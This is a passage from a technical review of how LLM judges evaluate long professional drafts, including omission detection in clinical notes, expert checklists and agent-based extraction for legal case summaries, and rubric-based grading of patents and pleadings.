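| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 89.5% | 58.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Four of these designs include no question about omissions, so their scores near 50% are expected. The other four reach only 54% to 63%, and even those scores overstate their practical value, because a real user doesn't have a complete copy of the note to compare. On single notes, the best scored design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The yes/no judges with a question about completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission and about a third of the complete ones.

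### Rewording, voting and prompt optimization

The table also shows that the simple remedies help only a little. Asking about completeness raised $D$ for omissions by about five points on average, using a score instead of yes or no raised it by another five, and asking eight times raised it by less than four.

The researchers then reworded the prompt of a judge from their own production system. The original prompt stated that omissions are not errors, and deleting that statement didn't help ($D$ went from 51.8% to 50.5%). Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised $D$ to 55.6%. The judge then flagged 25.6% of the notes with an omission, up from 13.1%, and still wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes, the same share as before. No other rewording helped without a drawback.

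Automatic prompt optimization did no better. The researchers used GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples, has a language model analyze the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores higher. On consultations the optimizer had not used, the rewritten prompts changed $D$ by −2.3 and +0.4 points, both within the noise.

An earlier run of the optimizer had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It scored only 54.9%, but reasoning was switched off, which left the judge no room to follow the instruction. With a reasoning budget, the same prompt was one of the two methods that worked.

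### Listing the facts first

Both successful methods replace the question "Is anything missing?" with many questions such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" The idea is older than this study. A 2023 method called MED-OMIT already listed facts to find omissions in medical summaries. The new version runs as a pipeline:

1. A model extracts about 39 facts from the transcript, without access to the note.
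2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge marks each fact as fully recorded, partly recorded or absent.
4. A further check looks again for any fact marked absent and must quote the note if it finds one.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The alternative is a single call with the optimized prompt and a high reasoning budget. The call returns a score, and the researchers flag any note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

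| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Flags notes with an omission | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Flags notes missing a critical fact | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Flags complete notes | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The pipeline costs ten times as much, but a doctor can act on a finding like "the clindamycin allergy is missing" in seconds, whereas a doctor given a score of 9 has to reread the whole note against the transcript. Both methods miss most omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites another study in which clinicians who had the source document in front of them found about half of the omissions.

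As with support, averaging the verdicts hides a single fault. Average coverage was 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission, so no threshold on the average separates them well. On 47 held-out consultations, the best such threshold found 7.6% of the omissions. The rule about critical facts found 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same false-alarm rate.

On that subset, the researchers also tested how much of the gain comes from the list, from reasoning, and from asking for a verdict on each fact.

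| Judge | $D$, omitted |
|---|---|
| One score, no reasoning | 57.0% |
| One score, with the list of facts in the prompt | 63.4% |
| One score, with high reasoning | 67.0% |
| One score, with both | 69.9% |
| A verdict on each fact, no reasoning | 78.6% |

The list alone provides about a third of the improvement, and separate verdicts provide the rest. The table also shows that with high reasoning, an ordinary prompt scored 67.0% and the optimized one 66.9%. The researchers didn't test whether the ordinary prompt could also flag single notes reliably, so it's unclear whether the single call works because it lists facts or just because of the reasoning.

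Listing facts is less reliable for detecting added or altered content. The pipeline's coverage score correctly ordered only 66% of the pairs with such content, compared with 94% for the best ordinary judge, because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the note. A team that uses such a pipeline still needs to check separately whether the source supports the note's statements.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

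Neither method can find an omission when the same fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The benchmark's main test has 57 such pairs. In one, the examination section no longer records a finding, but the doctor's impression still refers to it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes, and the single call flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

It's debatable whether these are failures. The note still contains the fact, and in 37 of the 61 pairs of this type in the full dataset, the remaining mention is in the assessment and plan, where someone reading the whole note would find it. But in 55 of the 61, the remaining mention is under a different heading from the one where the fact was removed. A doctor who reads only the examination section would conclude that the examination was normal.

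The researchers suggest measuring coverage section by section, so that the evaluator can flag facts that appear in the wrong section. This would also help with evaluating patents, where the location of a feature has legal consequences. For example, an inventor's key variant may appear in the specification but in none of the claims, and an evaluator that searches the whole document would count it as covered.

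### Other models, other studies and real notes

The results depend partly on the judge model. With the plain completeness prompt and one answer per note, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of complete notes, compared with 4.7% and 5.7% for the GPT model. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the difference. On the test subset, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1% for both, a pipeline with Gemini as its checker found 22.1% of omissions and the plain Gemini judge found 16.5%, so a stronger judge narrows the pipeline's advantage. But Gemini also did much better on added or altered content ($D$ of 96%) than on omissions (68%).

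Other researchers mostly report the same pattern, according to the study's review of related work. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) found that a clinical judge was about half as sensitive to deletions as to modifications, in three languages. DeLucia and colleagues (2026) found that judges performed at or slightly above chance when assessing whether medical chatbot answers were complete.

Hussain and colleagues (2026) got the contrary result in a study of mental-health chatbots that measured detection by F1. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* attributes the reversal to differences in task and metric. The metric could matter a lot because F1 depends on how common the errors are. A judge that flags 40% of faulty texts and 32% of sound ones is nearly useless, yet its F1 rises from 0.19 when 10% of the texts are faulty to 0.50 when 60% are. A judge can therefore get a higher F1 for omissions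 than for invented statements just because the data contain more omissions.

The study also calls for some caution because its authors designed the pipeline themselves and work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools. The pipeline finds omissions in much the same way as the team created them, and the same model extracted the facts for both. A physician sided with the pipeline in all ten disagreements the team selected, but that physician is one of the authors.

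The best evidence against circularity comes from a deliberately crude judge that the team built with different prompts and a different extraction model. It also checks facts one by one, and its $D$ was 82%, compared with the pipeline's 80% on the same pairs. The team has released the benchmark, prompts and judgments, so others can check the results.

The team also ran its judges on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no fault in the other 174.

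| Judge | Flags notes with a confirmed omission | Flags notes with no confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Real notes lack more facts than the test notes do, so both methods flag more overall. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that the panel missed. When the researchers lowered the single call's threshold to flag only scores below 8, it found 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. That was slightly more omissions than the best of the eight designs found, with half as many false alarms. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in about three-quarters of them the flag included the missing fact that the panel had confirmed.

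### Checklists written by experts

Experts can decide once what every document of a given type should contain, instead of having a model list the facts in each source. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 examples of 11 professional writing tasks, with a checklist for each task developed with experts or from established protocols. The checklist for summaries of legal cases took more than ten hours of expert work and has 26 items, including the filing date, the remedies sought and the terms of any settlement. The checklist for clinical notes has 29 items, and the one for statements of facts for a court has 41.

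The evaluation still needs a human-written reference. For each checklist item $c_i$, a model copies out what the draft says about it, $H(c_i)$, and what the reference says about it, $R(c_i)$. A judge then decides whether each includes everything in the other. Recall is the share of items for which $H(c_i)$ includes everything in $R(c_i)$, and precision is the share for which $R(c_i)$ includes everything in $H(c_i)$.

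Scoring a draft against a checklist of required items avoids one weakness of overlap metrics, since the draft's wording and order no longer matter. The best of 11 models, all from early 2025 or before, had an average F1 of only 26.8%, but models wrote something relevant to more than 67% of the required items. A checklist that records only whether the draft mentions a medication, and not whether the dose is right, would therefore score these drafts far too high.

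*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used the same 26 items to evaluate summaries of 100 US civil rights cases, whose files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Most items can have several values. For example, a case may have five defendants, and a summary that names four of them should get most of the credit. The paper's reference-based method, GAVEL-Ref, therefore extracts a list of values for each item and compares the lists. A single value that is correct but less complete than its counterpart gets half a point.

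Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the expert summaries contained facts that fit none of the checklist's 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts per summary. GAVEL-Ref compares these facts separately and weights them by how much of the reference they take up, about 11% on average.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 12 models tested, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 55%. For ten of the 12, precision was at least ten points higher than recall, so omission was a bigger problem than invention. Recall was low partly because the models wrote less than the experts. On the longest cases, most commercial models wrote 500 to 800 words, while the experts wrote about 1,200.

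The omissions followed a pattern, however. Gemini scored 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date but 0.12 or less for each of the three settlement items. Settlements are rare and usually appear near the end of the files, while the parties' names recur throughout. When a model worked through the files in chunks and filled in the checklist as it went, recall was 28 points higher than the average for the five best models' summaries, so most of the missing information could be found in the files.

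### Filling the checklist from the case files

An evaluator that fills in the checklist from the source needs no expert summary. Dou and colleagues call their system for this GAVEL-Agent. It gives a language model six tools:

- list the documents in the file
- read a passage of up to 10,000 tokens
- search the documents for a text pattern
- view the checklist so far
- add a value to an item
- replace the values of an item

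Every entry must include a verbatim quotation and its location so that a lawyer can verify it. After each step, the model's prompt contains a fresh summary of which documents it has explored, what it has extracted and what it did recently, with the full text of only the last five results. The agent worked best when the researchers ran it 26 times, once for each item.

They compared the results with checklists that people had filled in from the expert summaries.

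| Method | Model | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction | GPT-5 | Expert summary | 72.2 |
| Whole file in one prompt, one item at a time | GPT-4.1 | Case files | 46.9 |
| GAVEL-Agent, one run per item | Qwen3 30B-A3B | Case files | 43.5 |
| File in chunks | Qwen3 30B-A3B | Case files | 38.8 |

The agent came close to GPT-4.1 while using a much smaller open model and 36% fewer tokens. Both scored far below the 72.2 that GPT-5 achieved with the expert summaries. The difference in models may explain part of this gap, and all of these models are well behind the best of late 2026.

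The gap has another cause, which a better model wouldn't necessarily remove. The correct answers came from the expert summaries, so a method that finds a genuine court ruling in the files loses points if the expert chose not to mention it. Extracting information from the files therefore also requires guessing what the expert considered worth including, which isn't necessary when working from the summary. Dou and colleagues attribute the chunk method's low score to errors that persist from one chunk to the next, but some of its extra entries may be true facts that the experts left out.

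The agent transferred well to a new field, plain-language summaries of medical reviews. A biology student prepared a 29-item checklist for these summaries in eight hours. The agent scored 39.5 with it on ten reviews, the best result of the methods compared, while using at least 77% fewer tokens. These scores measure only how well the agent fills in the checklist. A full evaluation would also have to compare the completed checklist with a draft, which adds more errors.

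### Questions drawn from the source

Question answering can measure coverage without a fixed checklist. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, have a language model write 6 to 12 questions about the key information in the source and rank them by importance. The model then tries to answer each one from the draft alone. If $Q$ is the set of questions and $n_a$ is the number that the draft answers,

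$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n_a}{|Q|}$$

If a patent summary answers six of eight questions, it scores 0.75, and the writer can see from the two unanswered questions what to add. The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A summary with the wrong closing pressure still counts as answering "At what pressure does the valve close?", so finding the error requires a separate comparison with the source.

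The method's Kendall correlation with human ratings of coverage was 0.74 for patents, 0.52 for government reports and 0.26 for Reddit posts. The older QuestEval reached 0.11 for patents. The patent result rests on little evidence. The test used 30 patents, with only the abstract and patent claims as the source, and summaries by six models, none newer than GPT-3.5. All the correlations reported for factual consistency on patents are multiples of 0.2, as they would be for a ranking of five systems. The 0.74 therefore probably shows that the method can rank a few systems of very different quality, but it is little evidence of the method's accuracy on a single summary.

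The weak point is the choice of questions. Human evaluators found that 92% of the questions asked for key information and 98% could be answered from the source, but only 60% of the question sets covered all the key aspects. With the other 40%, a draft could answer every question and still omit something important. The evaluators also found that one in eight "no answer" verdicts was wrong because the information was there.

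Asking more questions didn't reliably help. On scientific papers, three to six questions gave a correlation of 0.67, six to twelve gave 0.44, and twelve to eighteen gave 0.58. On news articles, nine to fifteen worked best. With only 12 systems to rank on the scientific papers, much of this variation could be due to chance.

### Which facts matter?

Even with better extraction, an evaluator must still decide which facts a draft needs. The crude fact-checking judge in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* extracted about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because a sensible doctor wouldn't record all 62. Changing the pipeline's rule to include supporting facts as well as critical ones raised detection from 24.6% to 59.0%, but it also raised false alarms from 2.7% to 35.7%. In the same team's audit of commercial scribes, the share of notes with a reportable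 problem ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the review instructions.

Coverage therefore needs a weight $w_i$ for each fact $i$ in the source:

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, z_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the draft contains the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Take a consultation with 40 facts, one of which is a severe allergy. Note A omits only the allergy, while note B omits 12 minor details.

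| | Note A, without the allergy | Note B, without 12 details |
|---|---|---|
| All facts count equally | 97.5% | 70% |
| The allergy counts 20 times as much | 66% | 80% |

Weighting facts by importance reverses the ranking, but the transcript doesn't show how important each fact is. Repetition is a poor guide to importance, because a patient may mention an allergy once and a sore knee six times. Asking a model to grade importance helps only if the model has a clear standard. Without written guidance, two models showed little agreement when grading the same clinical facts. The pyramid method provides weights, but it needs several human-written versions of each document.

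Longer drafts are not necessarily better. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written notes with notes by experts. Raters found the AI notes more thorough, but they found the experts' notes more succinct and gave them a slightly higher overall score, 4.25 against 4.20. Even so, they preferred the AI notes more often, 47% of the time against 39%. Some of the paper's authors work for Suki, which makes an AI scribe. An evaluator that rewards every additional fact would give the experts' notes no credit for being succinct.

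Which omissions matter depends on who will use the document. A specialist who receives a referral needs the test results and the question to answer, while an insurer may need dates and procedures. For a patent application, it also depends on the law. If the invention only works above a certain temperature, the application must include that limit, but it can leave out how the inventor came up with the idea. A fixed checklist can cover requirements that recur across documents, such as allergies or filing dates, but not an unusual detail on which a particular invention or lawsuit depends.

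A practical solution is to combine the checklist with a list of facts from the individual source, which an expert edits before the evaluator judges any drafts. A patent attorney could mark each feature in a disclosure as essential, useful or optional on first reading. The evaluator would then fail a draft only if an essential feature is missing, and list missing useful features for review. The attorney does this only once per invention, however many drafts follow.

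## How do LLM judges grade qualities that cannot be checked statement by statement?

A draft can pass every check for support and coverage and still be useless. For example, if an inventor's disclosure never explains how to make the key part, a skilled engineer can't build the invention from a patent description that repeats the whole disclosure correctly. A pleading, the document in which a party sets out its case to a court, can report the client's account faithfully and still rely on a hopeless defense.

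Sections of a draft can also contradict each other. Software could compare every pair of statements, but a specification with 1,800 claims has about 1.6 million pairs. Evaluators usually leave checks like this to an LLM judge that reads the whole document and applies a rubric.

### A patent judge step by step

Pat-DEVAL, with which Yoo and Pan check generated patent descriptions against academic papers, is a judge of this kind. The prompt casts the judge as a senior patent examiner who must read as a "person having ordinary skill in the art", the imaginary competent practitioner whom patent law uses as a yardstick. The judge works through four steps in a single response:

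1. It compares the paper and the description element by element.
2. It applies section 112(a) of the US patent statute. The description must let a skilled person reproduce the invention without "undue experimentation" and must show that the inventor possessed it.
3. It checks the document's structure, its consistency across sections and its legal language.
4. It gives four scores from 1 to 5, with a short justification.

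Yoo and Pan give an example of a fault for each of the first three steps:

| Step | Source paper | Generated description | Judge's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical comparison | A gating module that uses Gumbel-Softmax, a specific mathematical method | A "filtering unit" | The specific method is missing |
| Legal test | A parameter, λ, set to 0.01 for stable convergence | "An appropriate value" | Too vague for a skilled reader to reproduce the results |
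| Form | A flowchart in Figure 3 | The list of drawings includes Figure 3, but the detailed description never discusses it | The sections are inconsistent |

In the second example, the legal step tests whether a skilled reader needs the missing number. A support check would pass "an appropriate value", because 0.01 is one, and a coverage check would report only that the number is missing. The judge's answer is debatable, because the law allows routine experimentation. The omission may be harmless if any engineer could find a workable value in an afternoon.

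The judge also can't settle the full legal question, because Pat-DEVAL leaves out the patent claims. US law requires a description to enable everything the claims cover. A description might fully explain one version of the invention and still be inadequate for a claim that covers a hundred versions.

### Agreement with patent professionals

To test the judge, Yoo and Pan had Llama-3.1-70B write descriptions from 146 papers, and three certified patent professionals scored every description. The professionals agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). Pat-DEVAL and the competing LLM judges all ran on Qwen3-32B, so differences between them come from the method.

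| Method | Average correlation over the four scores | Correlation for legal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| G-Eval | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Pat-DEVAL | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Pat-DEVAL without the skilled-reader role | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Pat-DEVAL with one overall score instead of four | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Pat-DEVAL with "Let's think step by step" instead of the legal steps | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Removing the legal steps worsened the judge's performance the most, so the judge seems to benefit from being told what the law requires. Given the sampling error with 146 drafts, the 0.73 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.80, still well above G-Eval's 0.45.

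However, one model wrote all the drafts, so the differences between them come largely from the papers, some of which are harder to turn into a patent. The test doesn't show whether the judge can rank different drafting systems or find the subtler faults in drafts from a much stronger model.

The plain average can also hide a fatal legal defect. A draft that fails on legal compliance can still average 4, and a 4 on Yoo and Pan's scale means that the draft satisfies the enablement requirement.

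Finally, a high correlation doesn't mean that the scores are calibrated. Suppose professionals give five drafts overall scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the judge rates the worst draft "acceptable" when the professionals consider it a fatal failure. A law firm that wants to use a score of 4 as a pass mark needs to know how many passing drafts its attorneys would reject, and Yoo and Pan don't report this.

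### Criteria for the individual case

Pat-DEVAL applies the same four dimensions to every invention. General dimensions work less well for a pleading, because the right defense depends on the dispute. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal work, therefore uses separate criteria that legal experts wrote for each case. In 40 of its tasks, a model drafts a complaint or a statement of defense from a client's rambling account, which contains wrong legal terms, unreasonable demands and misleading details.

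Each drafting task has about 23 criteria. Those for a complaint include the right court, the proper parties, the most favorable legal basis for the suit and the correct amount of money. Those for a defense cover the choice of main argument, objections to jurisdiction, missed deadlines and challenges to the damages. Formal presentation carries less than 10% of the weight, although the LLM judge deducts ten points for each error in citing the law.

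Some models did what the client asked even when the client had no right to sue or had chosen the wrong court. The criteria exposed this fault, whereas checking only whether the source supports each statement would reward it, because such a draft is faithful to its source. GPT-5 earned 61% of the available points for complaints and 76% for defenses.

Shi and colleagues tried three LLM judges on 20 of the drafts, and the judges' scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.71 to 0.75. This is encouraging, but 20 drafts are too few for a precise estimate. The correlation for Gemini 3 Pro, the judge they chose, was 0.715, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.88.

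A criterion can also be too broad for a clear verdict. If it asks whether a draft cites the right law and applies it to the facts, a judge has to decide how to grade a draft that does only one. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticizes PLAWBENCH for this and divides its own criteria into single yes-or-no questions. Its benchmark has 649 Chinese legal questions and 12,337 criteria, about 19 per question. The answers are shorter than a pleading, but the method could apply to pleadings too.

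Criterion $j$ carries $p_j$ points, from −10 for a serious error to 10 for an important strength. If $z_j$ is 1 when the answer meets the description in the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j p_j z_j}{\sum_j \max(p_j, 0)}$$

The judge decides only each $z_j$, and a program calculates the score from them. In a sample of 50 questions, the judge and an expert agreed on 79% of the criteria on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. That leaves about four disagreements per answer. Many of them cancel out when the scores are averaged over questions, so the judge and the experts put about 90% of model pairs in the same order. But for a single answer, four wrong verdicts could easily change the result.

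Case-specific criteria are also expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on 872 questions, or $177 each, and later discarded about a quarter of the questions.

### Narrow questions and quoted evidence

Users' complaints can show which criteria matter, but they are often too vague for a judge to apply. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) studied this using a year of doctors' feedback on an AI scribe made by Suki, the researchers' employer. One of the most common complaints was that information appeared in the wrong section of a note.

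The team split this complaint into narrower questions, such as whether a sentence in the patient's history contains a treatment plan or a definitive diagnosis. Each question has rules about what is allowed. For example, a symptom in the patient's own words belongs in the history.

A separate judge handles each criterion. It must quote the note or the transcript before it gives a verdict, so a reviewer can check the basis for every flag. The judge also receives a list of facts that a model extracted from the consultation, but the transcript takes priority if the two disagree.

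To test the judges, Gupta and colleagues took 40 clinical notes written by people and made 126 faulty versions, each with one misplaced passage. A judge given only the broad complaint found the misplaced passage in all 126, while the narrow judges found it in 109. But the broad judge also flagged 28 of the 40 original notes (70%), while each narrow judge flagged between 2% and 26% of them. Half of the broad judge's flags on the original notes concerned material that the narrow rules expressly allow. The broad judge had no definition of "the wrong section", so it applied a stricter template of its own.

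Part of this difference came from the narrow judges' more detailed prompts, so the team repeated the comparison with equally detailed prompts for both versions, on three of the four types of misplacement. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge model | Narrow questions, each scored separately | One broad question | Narrow questions, note fails if any judge flags it |
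|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Narrow questions are better for finding out what is wrong with a note, but a single broad question is better for deciding whether the note needs attention, because false alarms add up when any one of several judges can fail it. Asking four narrow questions also cost about four times as much as asking one broad question, at $24.71 per 1,000 notes against $5.90.

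How a complaint is split into questions also matters. Gupta and colleagues tried questions about types of content, such as any treatment decision outside the plan, without naming the section where it had wrongly appeared. Gemini still found 91% of the planted faults with these questions, but on average each question led it to flag 67% of the original notes.

These results probably overstate how well the judges work on real notes. The narrow judges found only 13% of the cases of misplaced content that doctors had marked, and only 24% of the judges' flags were correct. Doctors often marked something subtler than a moved sentence, such as a plan that belonged in the assessment. Across 1,446 real notes, doctors tended to give lower ratings to notes with more detected defects, but the correlation was only −0.15.

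### Grading the parts before the whole

Narrow verdicts don't directly show how good a long document is as a whole, but judges miss more when they assess a long text in one go. In *Monocle* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a judge first scores each part of the document and explains the score. A second judge then receives all the parts with their scores and explanations, and grades the whole document.

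The second judge needs the text as well as the scores. If a patent's summary says that a valve closes at 3 bar and the detailed description says 8 bar, each section may still score well on its own. A judge needs both sections to find the contradiction.

The judges can also learn from other documents that people have scored. These examples show how strictly to grade, but they don't serve as model answers for the draft. To save space, the second judge's examples include only the scores and explanations for each part and for the whole, not the text.

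Wang and colleagues tested Monocle on 92 scientific papers that language models had written from supplied equations and results. Students scored the sections and the whole papers. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Spearman correlations with the students' overall scores were:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Whole paper at once | 0.23 |
| Whole paper at once, with scored examples | 0.21 |
| Parts, then whole | 0.35 |
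| Parts, then whole, with examples for the parts | 0.48 |
| Parts, then whole, with examples for both | 0.55 |

With only 92 papers, the rise from 0.23 to 0.35 could be due to chance. The scored examples produced a larger gain, but its size depended on which examples Wang and colleagues used. They ran the judge several times and asked people to score the texts on which its scores varied most. Randomly chosen examples gave a correlation of only 0.39. A team with little expert time could use the same method to choose which drafts its experts grade.

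The best result, 0.57 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is modest, and all the models are old. The students also had the original human-written paper beside them. They were told that a draft need not match it, but it may have influenced their scores.

### Rubrics that hide a reference

A rubric based on one expert's solution can penalize good answers that differ from it, which is the problem reference-free evaluation is meant to avoid. Suppose a supplier is sued for late delivery. One expert argues that a flood made delivery impossible, and the evaluator turns this argument into three criteria: the draft blames the flood, cites the law on unforeseeable events and attaches a weather report. Another lawyer's defense, that the buyer had agreed to a later date, may be just as good, but it fails all three criteria.

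In the notation used for evaluators earlier, the score appears to have the form $M(x, y)$, because the judge never receives the reference. But if the criteria $C$ come from the reference $r$, the score is really

$$M\big(x, y, C(r)\big)$$

Such a rubric no longer penalizes different wording, as BLEU does. It still penalizes a different choice of argument or content.

Both legal benchmarks carry this risk. For case analysis, a separate task from drafting, Shi and colleagues' judge treats an expert's answer as the truth, and its prompt requires "strict literal matching" with the rubric. Some points also require the reasoning to follow a fixed order, which can be legally necessary. In a dispute over cryptocurrency-mining machines, for example, a court has to decide whether the sale was lawful before deciding whether the seller broke the contract. In other cases, the order could reflect how one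 expert likes to argue.

In *LEXRUBRIC*, experts write a reference answer before they write the criteria. In one example, a car secures three debts. The model correctly ranks the repair shop first, the holder of a registered mortgage second and the holder of a later pledge third. It gets 26 points for this ranking, but none for three criteria that require citations of particular articles of the Civil Code. One of those criteria combines the citation with a rule that the model states correctly, even though Chen and colleagues' guidelines require each criterion to test one thing.

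A legal answer may need citations, so the lost points aren't necessarily unfair. But the criterion should require that article because a competent answer needs it, not because the expert happened to cite it. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by having several experts draft criteria independently and then merging the lists. This helps if the experts remove one another's personal preferences, but if they only combine their lists, a draft has to satisfy everyone's preferences.

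### Independent evidence for every criterion

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter remedy. The benchmark tests AI agents on updating the user documentation of software projects. Each of the 205 tasks that need an update already has a human-written one, but every grading criterion needs evidence besides that update, such as the program's code, a test or a comment from a project maintainer.

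An AI agent first studies the software and works out what its users need to know. Another step turns the findings into criteria and compares several anonymous drafts for points the criteria don't yet cover. If only one draft includes something, the system must investigate whether readers need it. A model from a different family then challenges the criteria, and the two sides revise or remove any they can't justify.

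In one task, the agents had to explain how to measure the share of a program that its tests cover when the tests run in separate batches. The human version gave a workflow for one automation service, GitHub Actions, while one agent wrote general instructions with a few commands. The main criteria required only that a reader would know to save the data from every batch, combine them and apply the pass mark to the combined result. The agent's version met these criteria and scored 92.3 out of 100. It lost points for omitting a warning about misleading 0% figures. The human version contains this warning, but the benchmark's rule allows the criterion only if other evidence shows that readers need the warning.

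Some criteria in *DOGBENCH* apply only when a draft meets a condition, and the same approach would suit pleadings. A rubric could require evidence that the flood was unforeseeable if the draft blames the flood, and evidence of the buyer's consent if it relies on a later delivery date. The draft would then have to support any defense it uses, without being required to use either one. The rubric would still need a criterion for whether the chosen defense is sensible.

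Liu and colleagues also prevent good marks elsewhere from hiding a critical fault. If $\tilde q$ is the ordinary score out of 100, the final score is

$$q = \begin{cases} \min(\tilde q,\, 60) & \text{if the draft has a critical fault} \\ \tilde q & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A draft that meets 19 of 20 criteria but gives a dangerous instruction scores 60 instead of 95. The limit of 60 for drafts with a critical fault is a policy choice that the team did not derive from data. It doesn't guarantee the right ranking, since a draft with no critical fault and a score of 55 still ranks below the dangerous one. The benchmark therefore also reports how many drafts have no critical fault, which is more useful for deciding whether to publish.

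Project maintainers independently wrote criteria for 23 of the tasks, and the generated rubrics covered 91% of those criteria. About 40% of the generated criteria had no counterpart in the maintainers' lists, but more than half of these were routine checks that people often leave unstated. In a separate test, the LLM judge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 94% of 330 criteria, although one of the paper's authors had settled the disagreements in the human verdicts.

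The rule doesn't completely remove the reference's influence. The agent that researches the criteria can search the internet, so it may find the human version and then look for evidence for the same points. Two of the authors also work for a company that builds documentation agents.

A patent rubric could follow the same rule. It would include the criterion "states the value of λ" only if evidence from the disclosure and from a skilled practitioner showed that readers could not easily find a workable value themselves. The value's presence in the granted patent would not be enough.

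## Are human-written references correct, and do judges do better with them?

Comparing a draft with a reference makes sense only if the reference is right. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* includes an audit of 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as references for AI scribes. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that could matter to the patient. An imperfect reference could still help a judge that knows little about the subject, so it also matters how much having a reference helps judges.

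### Errors in clinicians' notes

The notes come from two public collections, PriMock57, which contains recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench, which contains simulated American consultations. An auditing model compared each clinician's note with the transcript and with the list of facts used in the omission benchmark, which one model had extracted and three further model calls had checked. The auditing model was instructed not to penalize valid paraphrase. It graded each discrepancy as minor or, if it could change the understanding or management of the patient, material.

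| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 310 | 185 |
| Wrong statement | 139 | 57 |
| Statement with no support in the transcript | 60 | 42 |
| Tentative statement recorded as certain | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |
| Average per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

In an example of the fourth type, a doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded this as a definite diagnosis.

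The finding that all 98 notes were faulty depends on a strict standard and on a single auditing model. PriMock57's notes are brief by design, so their writers probably left out many of the "missing" facts on purpose. The model's lists also tend to be long. On consultations the researchers wrote themselves, it listed about 42 required facts, while the researchers had listed 24.

Discrepancies other than missing facts are harder to dismiss. There are 4.8 material ones per note in PriMock57 and 3.0 in ACI-Bench. Some of the unsupported statements may be true, since a doctor can record something nobody said aloud. Counting only the statements the auditor marked as wrong leaves 2.6 per note in PriMock57 and 1.3 in ACI-Bench.

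The same extraction method found 646 of 650 facts that human authors had listed for other consultations. This shows that it rarely misses a fact, but not that the problems it reports in the notes are real. No clinician outside the team has checked those problems, but the team published each one with a quotation as evidence, so others can check them.

### How a wrong reference penalizes a faithful draft

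Suppose a reference note contains 30 statements, five of which have no support in the transcript, and omits six facts that belong in it. A perfect draft would contain the 25 supported statements and the six missing facts. Scored against the reference, it would get 81% precision (25 of its 31 statements) and 83% recall (25 of the reference's 30). A draft that copied the reference, including its errors, would get 100% on both.

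A reference that omits a lot can change how drafting systems rank, because it lowers a thorough system's score more than a terse one's. A model trained on notes by the same doctors who wrote the references could also gain points by learning their habits, such as recording a guess as a diagnosis. Expert summaries of court cases cause a similar problem because the experts chose to leave out some true facts in the case files.

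References can be incomplete even when the answer is only a few words long. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers to factual questions against references rejected 66 correct answers, mostly because the references were incomplete, but accepted only 5 wrong ones. For 26 answers that were marked incorrect against the references but that human annotators considered correct, judges that had only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges given retrieved facts gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it's wrong.

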